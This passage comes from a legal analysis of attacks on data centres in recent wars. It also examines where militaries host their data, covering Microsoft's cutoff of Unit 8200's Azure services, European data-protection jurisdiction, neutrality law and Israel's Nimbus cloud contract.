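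Moffett and Travers call the strikes "likely war crimes". They see no indication that the sites served military AI or were about to. They add that even military use might not have made the strikes lawful, because a drone cannot single out the military servers in a shared hall. Water, electricity and hospitals may also depend on the same building, which they give as a second reason. They say there is too little information to reach the same conclusion about the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran.

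Their point about drones is the weaker one. If the whole building is a military objective, a drone may be aimed at it, and harm to the civilian servers is a question of proportionality. Iran's own explanation is stronger evidence that the attack was unlawful. An attacker has to establish what a building is used for before attacking it, and Iranian television said the purpose of the attack was to find that out. Klonowska and Schmitt doubt this was the real reason and think Iran more likely suspected military use. Suspicion alone would not rebut the presumption that a building is civilian.

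On the public evidence, the strikes were therefore probably unlawful. To establish that they were war crimes, a prosecutor would also have to prove what the people who ordered them knew and intended.

### Whether data is an object

The law protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. The *Tallinn Manual* records a majority view that it is not, because data is intangible. On that view, an army that wiped a land registry without damaging any equipment would not have attacked a civilian object, though other rules protect some kinds of data, such as medical records. Opponents reply that people can alter and destroy data much as they can physical things, and that the rules exist to spare civilians such losses. The ICRC has argued that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection.

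Everyone accepts that the hardware destroyed in a drone strike is an object. The dispute is over whether data is one too, including the records that Amazon's customers permanently lost in the Emirates and Bahrain. If it is, an attacker who accepts the ICRC's approach to shared buildings must count the loss of those records separately from the price of the servers. Otherwise, the loss matters only through its consequences, such as a patient receiving the wrong treatment.

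Treating data as an object would also make the army's files themselves a potential military objective. An enemy could then lawfully delete them through a cyber operation, which would be much less harmful than a drone strike to a hospital whose data is stored in the same hall.

### The duty to keep military and civilian systems apart

Customary law also requires the defending side to take passive precautions, which are feasible steps to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from enemy attacks. The traditional example is keeping military bases away from towns. McKenzie and Massingham (2021), in *Taking Care Against the Computer*, apply the duty to digital infrastructure. The ICRC has called on states to separate, where feasible, the digital infrastructure that armies use from that used by civilians. Moffett and Travers compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in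 a residential area.

Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to comply. An army can stay out of shared data centres, as South Korea did by building its own defence data centre. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army can also rent commercial equipment that is separate from other customers' servers, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share a data centre, it can avoid those that hold hospital or banking data.

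The duty extends only to what is practicable, and armies may take the success of their operations into account. Israel argues that the big companies give it storage and advanced chips that state-owned data centres cannot match. Col. Dembinsky's account of Mamram's overloaded systems in late October 2023 supports this argument for the first weeks of the ground war. The argument is less convincing for Military Intelligence, which had used Amazon since at least the end of 2022. Israel also plans to reserve its Sirius cloud for security bodies, which suggests that it considers separation possible even with commercial suppliers. An army may also lose little computing power by choosing a building without hospital records.

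Separating military from civilian systems puts the army at greater risk, because a data centre with only military users is easier to identify and to attack lawfully. The rule is meant to have this effect, but it gives armies a reason to prefer shared buildings. The best time to separate systems is before a war, and Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine the danger to civilians later. The duty to separate falls on states, but the company usually decides where a customer's data is stored, so a state may have to require separation in its contracts. If the state fails to do this, its enemy is still bound by proportionality and the duty to take precautions.

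### How Russia and Ukraine justified their strikes

By October 2026 data centres had become regular targets in the war in Ukraine. In late September Russia said it had hit two sites in Kyiv because they provided fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). On 6 October it announced strikes on four more, to disrupt military logistics and troop control but also to reduce "the country's communications capabilities" (Xinhua, *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers*, 2026). Four days later it said that another Kyiv site handled military intelligence (Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes*, 2026).

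If true, the claims about troops and intelligence would probably satisfy the first part of the test. Weakening a whole country's communications would not, because each building needs its own military justification. Russia's argument about internet access is so broad that it would cover any commercial provider that carries an army's traffic, including the companies that serve the IDF.

Ukraine struck three of the six large data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, and a site used by the bank Sberbank. Kyiv described this as retaliation, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by the university research group DIESL. The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets and glucose monitors. The failure of glucose monitors could injure people and so might count as civilian harm. President Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media,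 but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that others soon disputed this. Even if he was right, fewer propaganda bots would be more a political gain than a military one.

Marko Milanovic and Schmitt examined both sides' arguments in *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Just Security, 2026). The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News reported their criticism that Ukraine had offered no confirmation of military use at the Russian sites, but omitted their assessment of Russia's own strikes.

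Additional Protocol I binds Russia and Ukraine and forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so neither can lawfully attack a civilian data centre in retaliation. If a Yandex site served the Russian army, Ukraine could attack it on that ground, even if its motive were retaliation. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the treaty, and it is disputed whether customary law bans reprisals as broadly. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed.

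## Hosting military data in Israel and in Europe

An army can make its data much harder for an enemy to bomb by storing it in a distant country, but it then depends on that country's law as well as on the company that owns the servers. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, faced this problem in 2025, when Microsoft cut off its access to some services. The case did not involve Mamram, and there is no public evidence that Mamram kept data in Europe.

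### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The commander of Unit 8200 met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, according to an Associated Press report carried in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. From 2022 the unit reportedly kept an archive of Palestinian phone calls in a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) recounts. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

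After press reports about the army's use of Azure, Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened in the Defense Ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call revealed the phone archive. According to leaked Microsoft documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data was stored in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later reported that the intercepted calls alone took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, as quoted by Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2025), a German anti-militarist research group. Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped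 to prepare deadly airstrikes, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If they are right, the Dutch site was contributing to military action.

The data left within days. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which later filed a complaint (*Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland*, The Irish Times, 2025), dates the start of the transfer to 7 August and alleges that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. Microsoft announced a formal review on 15 August. In the ICCL's view, this sequence put the evidence out of reach of European authorities. Microsoft responds that the customer chose to move its own data and that the move "in no way impeded" the investigation. The move may not have impeded it, but only because the investigators never meant to open the files.

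Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the review, which relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled specified services to a unit within the ministry. The press identified it as Unit 8200, but Smith did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press whether the identification was correct.

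An anonymous Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said instead that losing the ability to store these calls could harm national security. The official had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but the archive had reportedly been moved out seven weeks earlier, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon. The effect of losing the AI services is harder to judge because Microsoft has not specified them.

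Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic policy reviews, better guidance and reporting channels for staff, and a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. The clearance review may matter most, because a clearance can forbid an employee to discuss a customer's secrets with a manager abroad, and Globes had reported in May that Microsoft was investigating whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's work.

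The review could not establish what the archive contained or how Unit 8200 used it. Microsoft enforced its own ban on mass surveillance of civilians and did not decide whether anyone had violated the law of armed conflict. The ban is stricter on this point, because that law does not generally forbid armies from gathering intelligence.

### The company and the US government

A provider can cut off a customer faster than any court can, but it can enforce its terms only against conduct it knows about. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies* argues that such agreements are hard to govern by design. The Microsoft case supports this, because the company acted after a leak, three years after the archive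 began.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider such as Microsoft that receives a valid legal order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was resisting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. *Data Retention in a Cross-Border Perspective* (2025) warns that the US government can reach data that American companies hold in Europe, and that judicial checks on this access are lacking.

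European law generally recognises a foreign court's order for personal data only if an international agreement supports it, so a company may receive an American order that European law forbids it to obey. An army can protect its files by encrypting them and keeping the only keys. This works well for an archive, but most AI services need readable data.

### Whether European data protection law applies

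The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, who processes it on the controller's behalf. Here the Israeli ministry would be the controller and Microsoft the processor. The GDPR covers processing in the context of a processor's establishment in the EU, whatever the nationality or residence of the people concerned, so it can protect a Palestinian in Gaza. But under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, a foreign controller is not subject to the GDPR merely because it hires a European processor. The GDPR therefore applies to Microsoft Ireland but probably not to the IDF.

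A regulator can demand less of a processor than of a controller. The controller needs a legal basis for recording a phone call, while the processor's duties include following documented instructions, securing the data, warning the controller about unlawful instructions and obeying the rules on transfers out of the EU. The ICCL argues that Microsoft had "control" over the August transfer because it raised the storage limits. The GDPR would treat Microsoft as a controller if it had decided the purposes and means of the processing, but raising a limit for a customer looks more like following instructions. The transfer may also have been lawful, because the European Commission recognises Israel as having adequate data protection.

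The difference also affects the possible fine. The ICCL wants the regulator to consider the upper tier of fines, which goes up to 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $11.3 billion, based on the $281.7 billion in revenue Microsoft had last reported. The ceiling for breaches of most processor duties is 2 per cent.

Israel's security needs probably do not exempt Microsoft's data processing in Europe from the GDPR. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But in *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that this treaty rule concerns only member states. The GDPR also allows EU and member-state laws to restrict privacy rights for security or defence, but this does not extend to Israeli laws. The question remains unsettled because the court has not ruled on a European company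 that processes data for a foreign army.

Seizing the files would have been harder than regulating Microsoft. Customary law largely protects a state's military property from seizure by another country's courts, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to files on rented servers.

### What the Irish and Dutch authorities did

Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in regulating Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. On 4 December 2025 the commission confirmed that it had received a complaint, which was "currently under assessment". AFP (2025) named the campaign group Ekō as the complainant, while the Irish Times named the ICCL. The complaint asked the commission to investigate Microsoft's processing of Israeli military and government data and to halt any unlawful processing, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal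 Tracking, Activists Say* (2025).

In August 2025 the Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, said that he would ask for more information and that any criminal case was a matter for prosecutors (Arab News, *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof*). The economy minister gave parliament fuller answers on 23 September, in *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Teunissen and Karremans, 2025). Data centres do not have to tell the Dutch authorities what type of data they store. The minister had asked Microsoft, which could not confirm that it held the calls, and he had no legal power to inspect the servers himself.

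He also pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires hosting companies to act once they know of illegal content but does not let governments make them search for it. The act is of little help here because it covers services offered to recipients in the EU, and Unit 8200 is in Israel. On the Netherlands' own responsibility, the minister replied that a state is complicit only if it aids or assists the wrongdoer, and that the Dutch state had not done so. But the MP who had asked the questions had warned in *Motie van het lid Teunissen c.s* (Teunissen, 2025) that facilitating the storage put the country at risk of complicity.

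A second complaint reached the Dutch data protection regulator on 7 December 2026. It comes from Ekō and The Rights Forum, a Dutch human rights group, and concerns an Israeli government app rather than Unit 8200's archive, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). Palestinians need the app, Al-Munasseq, to apply for travel permits. To prove that they have returned to the West Bank, permit holders must send a selfie with their phone's location switched on. According to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*, Amnesty International examined a whistleblower's material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud.

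The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* shows that the earlier Irish complaint covered the same app. The groups now want the two regulators to work together, which suggests that the Irish case is still open after a year. They argue that the Dutch regulator has direct jurisdiction because the GDPR gives biometric data extra protection, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). This argument is weak because extra protection affects what Microsoft may do with a face scan, not which country's regulator takes the lead. Microsoft told the Anadolu news agency that it would answer any questions from regulators.

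Joop also writes that neither Veldkamp nor his successors followed up on his promise to look into the matter. That is a little unfair, since the economy minister, who was also answering for the foreign ministry, had at least asked Microsoft. But Microsoft had nothing to confirm, and the government then left the matter to the company's own review and to independent authorities.

### Neutrality and attacks on a foreign site

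The law of neutrality governs relations between states at war and states that stay out of the war. Its relevance to Gaza is doubtful, because many lawyers treat that war mainly as a conflict between Israel and an armed group. It is clearly relevant to the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when the archive was reportedly still in the Netherlands. NATO membership does not by itself make the Netherlands a party to that conflict.

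The main text on neutrality in land war is the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907, much of which binds states as customary law. It makes neutral territory inviolable and bars warring states from setting up military communications stations there. A neutral state must not allow such stations, but it need not stop private companies from carrying a warring army's messages over telegraph and telephone lines, as long as it applies any restrictions equally to both sides.

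Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts extended this exception to the public internet. There is a good argument for extending it to ordinary cloud storage too, since Microsoft sells that to customers of every kind. The argument is weaker for a segregated area built for an intelligence unit, and weaker still if the unit analyses intercepts there to choose targets, because that goes well beyond carrying messages. Iran could also object that sanctions keep its own army off the same servers. States have not settled these questions.

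The *Tallinn Manual* forbids a neutral state to "knowingly" allow military use of its digital infrastructure that violates neutrality. Its experts disagreed about whether a state must monitor for such use. The Dutch government could plausibly claim ignorance before 6 August 2025. That would have been harder afterwards, though by then the data was already being moved out of the Netherlands.

Even a Dutch breach of neutrality would not have entitled Iran to bomb the data centre at once. According to the *Tallinn* experts, Iran could act only if the Netherlands failed to end a serious violation. A strike on Dutch soil would also be a use of force against the Netherlands, so under the UN Charter Iran would have to justify it as self-defence, and storing another state's files is not an armed attack. Some governments accept force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop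 a threat, but many others reject this doctrine. So on the known facts a strike would have been unlawful even if the building met the definition of a military objective. Iran has a better argument on this point about the Emirates and Bahrain, because both host American forces.

### Israel's case for local hosting

According to Globes' reporting, as summarised by The Decoder, Amazon and Google agreed under Nimbus to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data away from foreign regulators. Globes considers Microsoft more exposed to pressure because it had no such contract.

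In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from cutting off Israel's access, even if Israel's use of their products breaks their terms of service. If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and keep the handover secret, the company must reportedly alert Israel by paying it a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country. An American order (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one (+39) 3,900. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied making them break the law.

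Storing data in Israel does not put it beyond the reach of foreign courts; if it did, Israel would have little need for the second clause. The CLOUD Act applies to an American company's servers near Tel Aviv just as it does to those in the Netherlands. US sanctions could also override a promise never to suspend service, though Washington is unlikely to impose them on the Israeli army.

An op-ed from the Israel Democracy Institute, *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, argues that Israel has bought local servers without gaining local control. The reported contract terms contradict its claim that Nimbus is bound by the companies' acceptable-use rules, but its broader point holds. If Google broke the contract, Israel could sue for damages, but it could not easily run the cloud without Google's software updates and engineers. The planned Sirius cloud would be harder to disable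 from abroad because it would be cut off from the internet, but it would still need the supplier's support over time. Erez Askal, Israel's AI chief, also warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies, according to The Jerusalem Post.

So far the Defense Ministry has mostly replaced one American supplier with others. Globes reports that the ministry's computing units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software.

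### Comparing the two risks

| Risk | Amazon or Google site in Israel | Microsoft site in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy strike | Within range of Iran. Lawful only if the site is a military objective and the attack meets the other rules | Much harder to carry out, and unlawful on the known facts |
| Suspension by the company | Reportedly barred by the Nimbus contract | Allowed by the terms of use, and used in 2025 |
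| Action by a European regulator | Unlikely, unless a European branch is involved in the processing | Possible, but slow so far |
| American legal orders | Possible | Possible |

An army usually recovers more easily from a suspension of its cloud service than from a strike on the data centre. Unit 8200 reportedly moved thousands of terabytes out of the Netherlands before Microsoft disabled anything, whereas Amazon could not restore data that its customers had kept only at the damaged Gulf sites. A suspension without warning would be more serious, especially if it stopped an AI service during an operation. Buying the same service elsewhere can take much longer than copying files.

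The best location therefore depends partly on the task. An archive can be stored thousands of kilometres away with little loss of speed, and an army can keep a second copy at home. AI that supports troops in combat works better nearby, where a strike is the greater danger. Ukraine moved much of its government data to foreign clouds after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the host countries wanted to help. Israel could expect less support from European countries for storing an archive of Palestinian phone calls there.

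Local hosting also increases the danger to Israeli civilians. If the army moves an archive from the Netherlands to a shared data centre near Tel Aviv, it avoids Dutch and Irish regulators, but Iran may then be able to lawfully attack a building that also holds servers used by a bank or hospital. The duty to take passive precautions does not forbid the move outright, but avoiding a foreign regulator is a poor reason for failing to find a site away from those customers.
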